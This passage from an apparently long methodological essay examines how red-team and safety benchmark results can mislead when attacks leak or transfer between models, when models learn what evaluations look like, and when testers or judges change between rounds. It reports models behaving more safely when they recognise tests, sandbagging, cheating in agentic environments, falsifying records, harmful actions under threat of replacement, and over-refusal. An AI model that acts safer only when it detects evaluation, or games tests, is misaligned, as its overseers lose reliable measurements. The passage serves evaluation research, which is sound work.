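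JailbreakBench counts as unseen in one of these studies and as public in the other. Both labels can be right, because exposure depends on the model and the date. GuardNet's own F1 also dropped, from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.71 on JailbreakBench. Its makers had used the 50 prompts to compare versions, so the drop combines the effect of version selection with that of a different kind of prompt.

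Fomin's main experiment separates exposure from difficulty better than either comparison. Fomin trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from the internal activity of a language model, using 18 datasets. For six of the datasets, Fomin measured accuracy once when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and once when it had seen nothing from that dataset. Accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher in the first case, even though the test prompts were not in the training data. The classifier had evidently learned patterns specific to each source, and a second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. The two accuracy measurements used different samples of each dataset, so the individual gaps are approximate. Still, the result suggests that a new test form may already be partly exposed if the same people write its attacks in the same style.

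### How far one leak spreads

A leak does more damage when attacks found on one model also work on others, because competitors can then use the record of one developer's red-team round to prepare for a test they have never taken. If the attacks don't transfer, the record is of little use to them.

The 2025 competition gives the best evidence on this. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models acting as agents in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers then replayed successful attacks from each model on the other models. Attacks worked best on the model where testers had found them, but many also worked on others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models generally worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

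Some attacks also worked across scenarios with very small changes. One template, in which testers changed only the harmful task, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on two models from Cohere and Meta. A form can therefore contain dozens of items that are the same attack, and a developer that sees one may be able to block the rest.

The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. The models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them with ten. The attacks also worked well on the two models from outside the competition.

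These figures may overstate how easily attacks spread. When an attack took several turns, the replay kept the first model's earlier replies in the conversation. The second model therefore started from a point where another model had already begun to comply, which it might never have reached by itself. The models also date from early 2025, and the attacks that still work on today's more robust models may be more specialised. But an evaluator can't safely assume that a leak matters only for the model it came from. Related models from the same developer are the most likely to be affected, and repeated evaluations compare those models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* announced a private leaderboard with regular updates to prevent developers from overfitting to known attacks.

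### Two releases, two forms

The studies of guardrails compared old and new prompts on one version of each model, so they could not separate the effects of exposure and difficulty. An evaluator can do better by testing two releases on both an old form, which may have leaked, and a fresh form that no developer has seen, drawn from the same stated population of attacks. Suppose the ASRs are as follows.

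| | Old form | Fresh form |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 20% | 20% |
| New release | 5% | 15% |
| Fall | 15 points | 5 points |

An evaluator with only the old form would report an improvement of 15 points. The fresh form shows that 5 of those points carry over to attacks that the developer has not seen. The other 10 are specific to the old form:

(20 − 5) − (20 − 15) = 10.

The old release serves as a control. It fails equally often on both forms, so we know that the fresh form isn't simply harder. If the forms differed in difficulty, the subtraction would remove only some of the difference. For example, suppose a new release is more robust by one unit of a(θ − b) in the logistic model, with no exposure at all. On a form where the old release fails 20% of the time, the new one fails 8.4% of the time, a drop of 11.6 points. On an easier form where the old release fails 5% of the time, the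 new one fails 1.9% of the time, a drop of only 3.1 points. We would then wrongly attribute the 8.5-point difference between these drops to exposure, when it comes from the shape of the logistic curve.

To avoid this, the evaluator can match the forms on the old release or compare odds instead of percentages. The odds of a successful attack are the ASR divided by one minus the ASR. In the table above, the odds fall by a factor of 4.75 on the old form and 1.42 on the fresh one, so the gap between the forms remains. In the example with no exposure, the odds fall by the same factor on both forms.

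The design also needs many items, because the result combines the sampling error of four rates. With 200 independent items per form, the 10-point estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 20. Running the same items on both releases usually narrows the interval somewhat. The evaluator should also run all four combinations with the same judge and number of attempts, which requires keeping the old release available.

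Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, did something close to this. Their old form was HarmBench, a public set of 200 harmful goals from early 2024, and their fresh form was a new set of goals that they had checked for overlap with it. They attacked the models with 13 known methods. Two older models had an average ASR of 60.0% on HarmBench and 58.7% on the new goals. Two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 19.8% and 22.8%. The ASR fell by 40 points on HarmBench and 36 on the new goals, so only about 4 points of the drop were specific to HarmBench.

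This is good evidence that the gap between those models was not mainly due to memorised goals. It is weaker evidence against memorised attacks, because the methods were public and the same on both forms, so a developer that had trained against them would have improved its models' scores on both. The newer models were also not successors of the older ones. They were the two most robust of the group, whereas DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, also fairly recent at the time, did no better on HarmBench than the older models. One of the older models, Qwen2.5-7B, came out in September 2024, after HarmBench, so it may have been exposed to the benchmark as well.

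Xu and colleagues also deliberately exposed the two older models to HarmBench by training them on it. The average ASR fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on the new goals, so almost all of the gain seemed to carry over. However, two columns of the published results are identical in all 13 rows, although they belong to different models and different sets of goals, so at least one is probably a copying error. The two unaffected comparisons still show falls of about 20 points for one model on HarmBench and 18 for the other on the new goals. If those results hold up, training on leaked items can produce some general hardening. The two-by-two design measures how far an improvement extends, but it cannot be used to determine whether the developer achieved it using the leaked items.

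### Attacks kept because they worked

Testers keep the attacks that succeed. If they use those attacks to compare releases, they will exaggerate the improvement since the old release, because a set of attacks that all succeeded against that release makes it look weaker than it was.

Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on the old release and keep the 200 that work. The new release also fails against 200 of the 1,000, but which attacks succeed against it is unrelated to which succeeded against the old release. On the 200 kept attacks, the old release has an ASR of 100% and the new one about 20%. The evaluator would report an improvement of 80 percentage points even though the new release is no more robust.

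As with the filter that did nothing, rerunning the kept attacks on the old release helps if they had worked by luck. But if they exploit weaknesses specific to that release, they will succeed every time, and the rerun will seem to confirm the 100% success rate.

The two-by-two design does not prevent this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the old form contains only attacks that beat the old release, while the fresh form is a random sample. The old release might then have an ASR of 100% on the old form and 20% on the fresh one, while the new release has 20% on both. The calculation would attribute 80 points to exposure even though no developer had seen any of the items. If testers develop the fresh attacks on the new release and keep those that work, the new release will instead look too weak.

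The evaluator should choose items by a rule that ignores how either release performed, such as drawing both forms of the test at random from one stock of attacks. If most of the stock is too weak to be useful, the evaluator can reasonably keep only the attacks that succeed against a third model. That model should not be closely related to either release, because related models share weaknesses.

The benchmark from the 2025 competition illustrates the problem. The organisers sampled up to five successful attacks for each scenario and each competing model. Each competing model therefore faces some attacks that were chosen because they beat it, while later models do not. If a later model has a lower ASR, part of the difference may come from this selection. The benchmark is better suited to showing that new models are still vulnerable, because the selection favours them.

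### The value of blocking known attacks

A developer might object that blocking known attacks still protects users. Many attackers copy what they find online, and a model that stops those attacks is safer than one that doesn't, however it handles new ones. Young makes a similar point about Qwen3Guard, which did very well on known attack patterns. Even skilled testers in the competition reused templates that worked, which also supports the objection.

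The objection is sound, but it supports only a claim about the attacks in the old form. If ASR on that form is low, a developer can fairly say that the new release resists those attacks. But people usually read a comparison between releases as covering the whole stated population of attacks, and a low ASR on the old form does not show that the new release is more robust to that population. Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that blocked almost every attack in fixed sets.

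How much the protection helps depends on the attacker. In the two-by-two example, suppose that 70% of real attacks are copied from the old form and 30% are new. The ASR falls from 20% to 8%, because 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8. It falls to 15% against an attacker who uses only new attacks. If a developer publishes both the 5% and the 15%, readers can calculate the ASR for the mix of attacks they expect.

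## Models that know how evaluations are designed

A model can learn what safety tests look like without seeing a single item. Researchers publish papers about how they build their tests and which answers count as safe, and developers may train models on that text. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) calls the result evaluation meta-knowledge and defines it as knowledge, stored in a model's weights, of the structural traits that characterise evaluations. Such knowledge can weaken comparisons of releases on a fresh form, which assume that nobody can prepare a model for attacks they have not seen.

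Suppose that in a test item the model is an office assistant, can read a manager's private emails, and learns that the company will soon replace it. A model with item memory has seen this scenario or a close copy in training, whereas a model with meta-knowledge has not seen it but has learned that unusual access and conflicting goals are common in tests that reward caution. The second model may then act cautiously without mentioning a test. If it writes that the situation looks like a test, researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness.

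Meta-knowledge also differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, for example because a high score on a test of dangerous skills would block its release. Meta-knowledge can affect a score without any intent by the model, and in a red-team evaluation it would usually make the model look more robust.

### Test-wiseness in people

The human counterpart of a model's knowledge of evaluation design is test-wiseness. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) quotes a 1965 definition of it as the capacity "to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or the testing situation, to get a high score. This skill is logically independent of knowledge of the subject. One sample question asks what Charles Dickens' book *Hard Times* is about. Only one of the four options, the difficult life of a factory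 worker, fits the title, so a candidate who has never heard of the book can still choose correctly.

Among Tsuchihira's 67 students, test-wiseness correlated at 0.38 with scores on an English listening test. This is weak evidence, because the test-wiseness measure was unreliable and students with better English may have understood its questions better. In an experiment with 252 students, Thoma and Köller (2018, *Test-wiseness*) found that people can learn the skill through training.

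Better questions leave less room for test-wiseness. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* explains that some flaws in multiple-choice questions point test-wise students to the answer. Some signs of an AI evaluation are flaws of this kind, such as a placeholder where a real name should be, and evaluators can remove them. Harmful requests are also a sign, but a red-team evaluation needs them because they are part of what it tests.

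Red teaming measures conduct, so personality questionnaires are a closer parallel than exams. Stricker (1967), in *Test-Wiseness on Personality Scales*, suggests that people who distort their answers may be good at judging which answers look desirable. A model could learn the same skill from text about what safety tests reward.

### Training models on descriptions of tests

Deckenbach and colleagues identified seven traits of evaluations: verifiable structure, conflicting goals, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, inconsistent environments, placeholders and unusual access. They generated about 106 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic documents describing these traits, roughly 15 million for each. They then continued training three open models on this text: Nemotron Super 49B, Qwen3 32B and GLM 4.7 Flash. As controls, they trained other copies of Qwen and GLM on random web pages. Nemotron's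 control in the published results is a "type-hints" version from earlier research that was trained on different synthetic documents.

The models were tested on five safety benchmarks. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks, and StrongREJECT asks harmful questions, in this case with a known jailbreak. Agentic Misalignment puts an agent in fictional scenarios that threaten its goals or continued operation. OR-Bench contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. Triggers has a hypothetical and a real version.

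| Model and extra training | Refusals, AgentHarm | Refusals, StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless requests, OR-Bench | Harmful actions, Agentic Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, none | 9.7% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron, evaluation traits | 30.7% | 55.9% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Nemotron, type hints | 16.5% | 18.6% | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3, none | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, evaluation traits | 22.7% | 33.9% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
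| Qwen3, random web pages | 5.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 41.7% |
| GLM, none | 50.0% | 95.5% | 26.1% | 18.7% |
| GLM, evaluation traits | 43.4% | 85.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM, random web pages | 44.9% | 95.2% | 43.5% | 8.0% |

Nemotron changed the most. After training on the evaluation documents, it refused 30.7% of AgentHarm tasks, up from 9.7%, and its rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. Qwen also refused more AgentHarm tasks and took fewer harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment.

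Deckenbach and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the model never mentioned an evaluation. A language model sorted the reasoning traces and agreed with a human annotator 87% of the time. In this subset, the trained Nemotron was still safer on five of six measures and refused 8.9 points more often on average. Qwen was safer on four, with an average increase of 9.1 points. An auditor searching the model's output for remarks about tests would find nothing suspicious in these responses, but the model may still have recognised a test without writing that down.

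GLM fits the pattern poorly. After training on the evaluation documents, it refused less often on both AgentHarm and StrongREJECT. On AgentHarm, the average harm score of the answers it did give fell from 49.5 to 36.5 out of 100. If we count each refusal as zero harm, its overall average there fell from about 25 to 21, so it became somewhat safer. On StrongREJECT, the same calculation gives a rise from about 0.19 to 0.59 on a five-point scale, so it became less safe.

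The control models' behavior also changed. GLM's harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell to 8.0% after training on random web pages, slightly lower than after training on the evaluation documents, so we can't attribute its improvement on that benchmark to knowledge of evaluations. The type-hints version of Nemotron showed about a third of the main version's drop. Training on random text instead reduced Qwen's refusals on every measure, so comparison with this control makes the evaluation documents look more effective. Knowing how evaluations are designed can make a model score safer, but it doesn't always do so. The evidence for this effect is good for Qwen, fairly good for Nemotron and mixed for GLM.

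### How a leaked design can bias a test with new items

If the design of a challenge leaks, scores could be wrong even though every item is new. The argument has five premises.

1. *Safety tests share features that are less common in real use.* Models can often tell the two apart, which would be impossible if there were no difference.
2. *Text about these features and the behaviour that tests reward gets into training data.* This is likely for published designs, although outsiders can rarely check what a developer used.
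3. *Training on such text makes a model act more safely when those features are present.* The Qwen and Nemotron results support this.
4. *The improvement is larger in tests than in real use.* Deckenbach and colleagues measured only benchmark behaviour, so their experiment leaves this open.
5. *The evaluator writes the new items to the old design.* Evaluators often have good reason to do this, because it keeps rounds comparable.

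The new items will therefore overstate the gain in robustness. Suppose an old release has an ASR of 20% both in tests and against the same attacks in real use. The new release has learned about test design, and its ASR is 12% in tests and 18% in real use. A fresh form with the old design will show a fall of 8 percentage points, although the real fall is only 2. Comparing an old form with a fresh one will not reveal the problem, because the ASR falls by 8 points on both.

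If both releases have the same meta-knowledge, both will look too robust, but the difference between them may still be about right. The comparison is misleading when the newer release has more of this knowledge or is more likely to act on it.

### Is the model just more cautious?

The most serious rival explanation is that text about harm and ethical dilemmas makes a model more careful everywhere. The higher scores would then reflect a real improvement rather than bias. Nemotron's results partly support this explanation, because its refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench also rose, from 4.5% to 12.2%, though Qwen's and GLM's fell slightly. But OR-Bench is itself a benchmark, so these results can't show how the models treat ordinary users.

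The controls do not rule out this explanation either. Random web pages differ from the evaluation documents in subject as well as in the information they contain about tests. A better control would use the same amount of synthetic text about harm and ethics with no mention of evaluations. Researchers could also present the same harmful request in a test-like setting and in one that looks like real use. If meta-knowledge is the cause, the trained model should improve more in the test-like setting.

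The traits also need separate experiments. A model that has learned to be careful with harmful requests is safer in use, because real attackers send them too, but one that becomes careful only when it sees placeholders is not. Deckenbach and colleagues trained on all seven traits together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

### What models recognise and how they respond

Models are fairly good at recognising evaluations when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety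 tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within months.

These scores depend on how researchers collect the transcripts. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, and that every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. They also measured only the ability to recognise a test when asked, not the tendency to think about tests unprompted or to act differently in them.

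Verbalised awareness can grow even when developers don't train on safety tests. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of o3's training meant to improve its capabilities. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a scenario they studied closely, the model reasoned more about oversight, but misaligned actions ended up about as frequent as before.

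A fall in verbalised awareness is also hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the same difficulty with o3 in a scenario about falsifying records. Between the end of capability training and release, the share of responses in which o3 reasoned about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

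Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which verbalised awareness had little effect. But the speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more after internal features linked to awareness were suppressed. We would expect this result if recognising tests had improved the model's behaviour, though the speaker says that questions about causation remain.

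Some models even behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models working as agents in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing its objective shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

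This suggests that a model's idea of what the test rewards matters more than whether it recognises a test. A model that guesses wrong may score too low, and one that has read about the design may guess right. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) is consistent with this. peralice put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat and added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If the difference is real, the same cue would distort a comparison between the two releases.

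### Tests that resemble real use

Deckenbach and colleagues recommend making evaluations more like deployment, so that meta-knowledge has less effect. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried this at the UK's AI Security Institute by closely imitating Anthropic's coding tool. When they ran ordinary tasks this way, the models could barely tell the results from the institute's own real usage. The best model picked the evaluation out of a pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models rated tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research as more test-like than real usage.

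A realistic environment removes only some of the cues that a model is being tested. Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task itself need not invalidate a test, because the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. Red-team evaluators should therefore first remove cues that real attacks lack.

Developers can also start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, kept the text up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult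 prompts. But it underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. It also can't replace red teaming, because it samples ordinary traffic, which contains few skilled attacks.

### Keeping the design secret

An evaluator can keep every item secret and still publish the design, meaning the kinds of scenario, the scoring rules and the behaviour that counts as a pass. Deckenbach and colleagues propose keeping descriptions of the protocol out of training data as well, and compare this to psychologists not telling participants a study's hypothesis. An evaluator can replace a single leaked item, but if the design leaks, new items of the same kind are compromised too, and changing the design makes the next round harder to compare with the last. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the test's objective is the most important part to protect.

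A test's design is hard to keep secret, because a developer with enough of the test's items in its logs can work out the design from them. Secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

Developers could instead filter descriptions of evaluations out of the training data. Cam (2026) argues for this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* but says the case still relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Filtering alone would probably not be enough, since o3's verbalised awareness rose during later training that contained no alignment tests.

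### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It might detect awareness that the model never puts into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built probes for six open models, including Qwen3 32B and an earlier version of Nemotron 49B, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Every probe distinguished test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probes' readings barely correlated with whether the model mentioned a test (correlations below 0.19).

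The probes may be detecting something other than awareness, since benchmark questions and user chats also differ in style and subject. A probe reading also doesn't show whether awareness changed the answer. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 that cheema discussed has a similar limit, because it comes from a judge's scores of internal readouts. To estimate the bias in an attack success rate (ASR), an evaluator could suppress the internal signal in both releases and run the same attacks again. If the ASR rises more for the newer release, part of its apparent improvement may depend on recognising the test. The evaluator would also need to suppress an unrelated signal as a control, because interfering with a model's activations can weaken its safeguards for other reasons.

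## Testers who learn between rounds

Testers also bring knowledge from earlier rounds. They may have better tools, more attacks that once worked, and experience with how a developer's models respond. If this knowledge still applies, they break the new release sooner than they would have a year earlier, and the release looks weaker than it is. People who retake ability tests also improve with practice, but in red teaming the testers' improvement lowers the model's score.

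Experience can also mislead testers. Suppose a team has one hour per goal and starts with the five methods that worked best on the old release. If the developer has blocked those five but left other weaknesses open, the team may spend most of the hour on methods that no longer work, while a newcomer without favourite methods might find an open weakness sooner. The new release then looks stronger than it is. An evaluator who knows only that the testers have become more experienced can't tell whether the score makes the release look stronger or weaker than it is.

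### Expert time to a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on one model across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024–2025. For requests related to biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time on the older model and more than 7 hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long.

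The two times cover different kinds of work. On the older model, the expert applied a public attack that the team already knew, according to Davies in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing. On the newer model, the expert had to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time it took someone else to invent the public attack. If AISI's testers had needed two hours to invent it, the ratio would have been about 3.5. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the figure as a rise in the time required to find jailbreaks, which fits the newer model better than the older one. Still, the 10 minutes were realistic, because any attacker could have used the public attack.

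AISI ran the tests six months apart and does not say whether the same people did both or what tools they had each time. If the testers had become twice as fast, the newer model would have taken them about 14 hours at their earlier speed, and the 40-fold figure would be too low. Davies says that attackers have met every advance in defence with more sophisticated methods, so the testers probably improved somewhat. But the team also reports its attacks to developers and helps to fix them. If the newer model's developer had received such reports, its defences may have been especially effective against this team's methods, and other testers might have needed less time.

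The choice of models also matters. Davies says the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. One model withstood attacks on biological misuse for about five hours, but attacks on other harmful topics for only about ten minutes. A different pair of models, or a different topic, could have given a much smaller ratio. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and AISI gives just one time per model, so we don't know how much the result would vary between experts.

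The figure is good evidence that one model's biological safeguards were much harder to break than another's with the attacks available at the time. Greater tester skill normally shortens the search, so it is unlikely to explain the rise. But the figure doesn't show that robustness in general rose 40-fold or that safeguards across the industry are improving at that rate.

### A contest with 464 testers

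A contest that compares many models in the same period reduces the problem of testers improving between rounds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results from the prompt-injection contest mentioned at the start. Of the roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the 13 models' attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

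The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of random labels, so that people would not choose targets by reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. Participants could still take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for another. GPT-5.1 joined only in the second of the two main waves, when many of its attackers may already have practised on the other models, so its score is not fully comparable with GPT-5's.

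The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a small change in who takes part could change the result. For example, if one skilled tester makes 10% of all attempts and succeeds 15% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 2% of the time, the overall ASR is 3.3%. If that tester skips the next contest, the ASR falls to 2% for the same model.

The published confidence intervals seem to ignore this. For scenarios in which agents use tools, the ASR was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That is roughly as narrow as if all attempts were independent, but attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

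1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Participants made 585 attempts on average. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the factor would be 6.8 and the interval would be about 2.6 times as wide. It would be wider still because some participants made more attempts than others.

Dziemian and colleagues also plotted successes against attempts and got a roughly straight line for each model. The line for a whole group can stay straight even when every participant improves, though improvement might be expected to steepen it. Suppose each participant makes 200 attempts and succeeds on 2% of the first hundred and 4% of the second. If people join at a steady rate, about half of the attempts at any time come from beginners and half from practised participants, so the pooled ASR stays at 3%. The line could also stay straight if people moved to harder scenarios as they improved.

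The lines for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found strategies that worked and were reusing them. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. In four of the groups, a single person had contributed all the attacks. These patterns suggest that some individuals learned during the contest, though a line could also steepen because a skilled person had just joined.

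To measure learning, the organisers would have to compare each person's later attempts with their earlier ones on the same model and scenario. Comparing all early attempts with all late ones would not be enough, because people who succeed early may be more likely to continue.

Replaying old attacks is another way to hold the testers' skill constant. The organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. 16% of them worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set includes 344 attacks that had beaten the older model, which makes that model look worse. Even if all 344 worked on it again, removing them would still leave a success rate of about 37% against the older model and at most 18% against the newer one, so selection explains only a small part of the gap. The replay still favours the newer model because nobody wrote these attacks for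 it. Testers who could study its responses might do considerably better.

### How experienced the testers are

Evaluators can account for testers' experience only if they record it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early large test of filters Anthropic built to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 became active. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and most of those invited had tried to jailbreak models before. Claude 3 Opus graded their written answers for skill, effort and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the applicants with the highest scores.

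These data cover everyone Anthropic invited and don't show who did the work. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, about 26 per active person. An hour from a full-time bug hunter may be worth many hours from a newcomer, so a later test with the same total could be much harder or much easier. A breakdown of the hours by experience would make comparisons between tests more informative.

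Testers can also learn how to satisfy the judge. In Anthropic's test, the judge was an automatic grader that compared each answer with a list of expected details. Participants found out which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that matched many items on the list without being very useful to an attacker. Testers who return with this knowledge may achieve a higher ASR even if they are no better at obtaining harmful help.

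### Automated testers with a memory

Programs can also learn between rounds if they keep their results. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes the attacks and another judges the responses. The system stores each result and uses it to choose later tests.

CART uses Thompson sampling to follow up on weaknesses. Suppose the target has failed f of n tests in a risk category. CART draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. It does this for every category and tests the one with the highest number. If the target has failed 4 of 10 tests in category A and neither of 2 tests in category B, CART will choose A about 77% of the time and B about 23%. It keeps testing B because two tests are too few to rule out a weakness.

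Stored results can bias the next round in either direction. If the new release fixes the weakness in A but introduces one in B, a tester that starts with the old record will waste many of its early attempts on A. If the weakness in A remains, the record gives the tester a head start. As with an agent's stored notes, the evaluator can measure the effect by running the test with and without the old record.

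The length of a test run also affects the measured failure rate. In one run of 99 tests, CART first tried each of 12 categories once and found no failures. Of the remaining 87 tests, 58 went to the two weakest categories. An evaluator who had stopped after 12 tests would have reported a failure rate of zero. A rate calculated later in the run describes how often a search aimed at weak spots succeeded, not how often the model would fail across all categories.

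Upgrading the attacking model can matter more than the record of earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested one fixed target, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven attacking models and seven judges. The average failure rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker and 57.8% with GPT-5.5. The choice of attacker explained 73.9% of the variation among the 49 results, the choice of judge 5.6%, and the pairing of the two 20.5%. They ran each combination only once, so the 20.5% also includes chance variation, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But GPT-5.5 found the most failures with every judge. An evaluator who switched to it between rounds could easily attribute the extra failures to a weaker release rather than to the better attacker.

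### Changes in instructions and judges

New instructions can change what the same testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one attacking model 45 versions of instructions based on five real red-team exercises. The attacker made 22,500 attacks on five open models. Its attack success rate was 21.7% when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without.

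An evaluator might add last year's best attacks to this year's instructions as examples. If the effect is real, this would raise the ASR even if neither the testers' ability nor the model had changed. But the evidence is limited. The five exercises differed in whether their instructions contained examples or definitions, so other differences between the exercises may explain part of the gap. Feffer and colleagues also used simulated testers, and people may respond differently.

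The experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of describing the harm more precisely in the instructions, because the researchers varied this deliberately. As the instructions became more specific, the ASR fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harms to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harms. For psychological harms, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Because the effect differed by topic, an evaluator can't correct for a change in wording with one standard adjustment.

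A new judge can also create what looks like a practice effect. If it counts partial answers as successes and the old judge did not, the testers will seem to have improved. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared judges in Garak, a widely used program that runs automated attacks. On about 23,000 responses from three models, it compared the verdicts of Garak's standard judges, which mostly apply fixed rules, with those of a language model. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

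Judges can disagree without changing the ASR, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But frequent disagreement means at least one judge is often wrong, and in one category they disagreed on 97% of responses. Erez and colleagues also checked the verdicts with a third model, which agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200. By this standard, the fixed rules were right 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%. The researchers estimate that scores could be off by up to 33 percentage points if all of a judge's errors went in the same direction.

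With a fixed set of attacks, the evaluator can solve the problem by saving the old responses and rescoring them with the new judge. This doesn't fully work for a tester like CART, because the judge's verdicts influence which attacks come next, and rescoring doesn't show which attacks the tester would have tried under the new judge. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven judges the same fixed prompts, failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. When GPT-5.5 chose its attacks in response to the verdicts, the rates ranged from 27.7% with Claude as the judge to 77.0% with Gemini.

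### A crossover design

An evaluator who still has access to the old release can measure the testers' learning directly with a crossover design, which is common in medical trials. Each participant receives both treatments, but the order differs between groups. The evaluator randomly divides the testers into two groups. Group 1 attacks the old release and then the new one, and group 2 does the reverse. Suppose the average times to a successful attack are as follows.

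| | Old release | New release | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (old first) | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Group 2 (new first) | 40 minutes | 180 minutes | 140 minutes |

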